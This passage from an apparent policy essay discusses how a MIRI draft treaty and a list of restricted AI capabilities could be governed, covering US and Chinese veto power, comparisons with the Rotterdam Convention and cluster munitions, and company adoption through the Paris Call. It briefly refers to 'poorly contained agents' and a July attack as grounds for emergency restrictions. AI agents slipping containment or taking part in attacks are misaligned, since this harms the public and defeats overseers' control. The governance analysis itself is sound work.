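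The draft's emergency power covers computing limits, chip clusters and research, but not the behaviour of agents, so it would also need widening. With that change, officials could have restricted large groups of poorly contained agents within days of the July attack, and a mistaken restriction would have done little harm.

Under any procedure, the United States and China would still have to agree. In the MIRI draft, either could veto a provisional listing, and each might do so if it valued the capability for hacking or military use. Any of the 167 parties to the Rotterdam Convention can block a listing, whereas the MIRI draft gives a veto only to these two states, but they have the most advanced AI. According to The Straits Times, senior American and Chinese leaders pledged further talks on AI safety in September 2026, but they named no capability that either country would give up.

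Other governments could start without them, as they did with cluster munitions. They would have an advantage that the cluster munitions states lacked, because American companies have already signed the Paris Call although their government has not. If these companies accepted a list directly, it could cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents wherever they ran. It would not cover agents from Google, Meta or the Chinese developers unless governments made accepting it a condition of selling in their markets.
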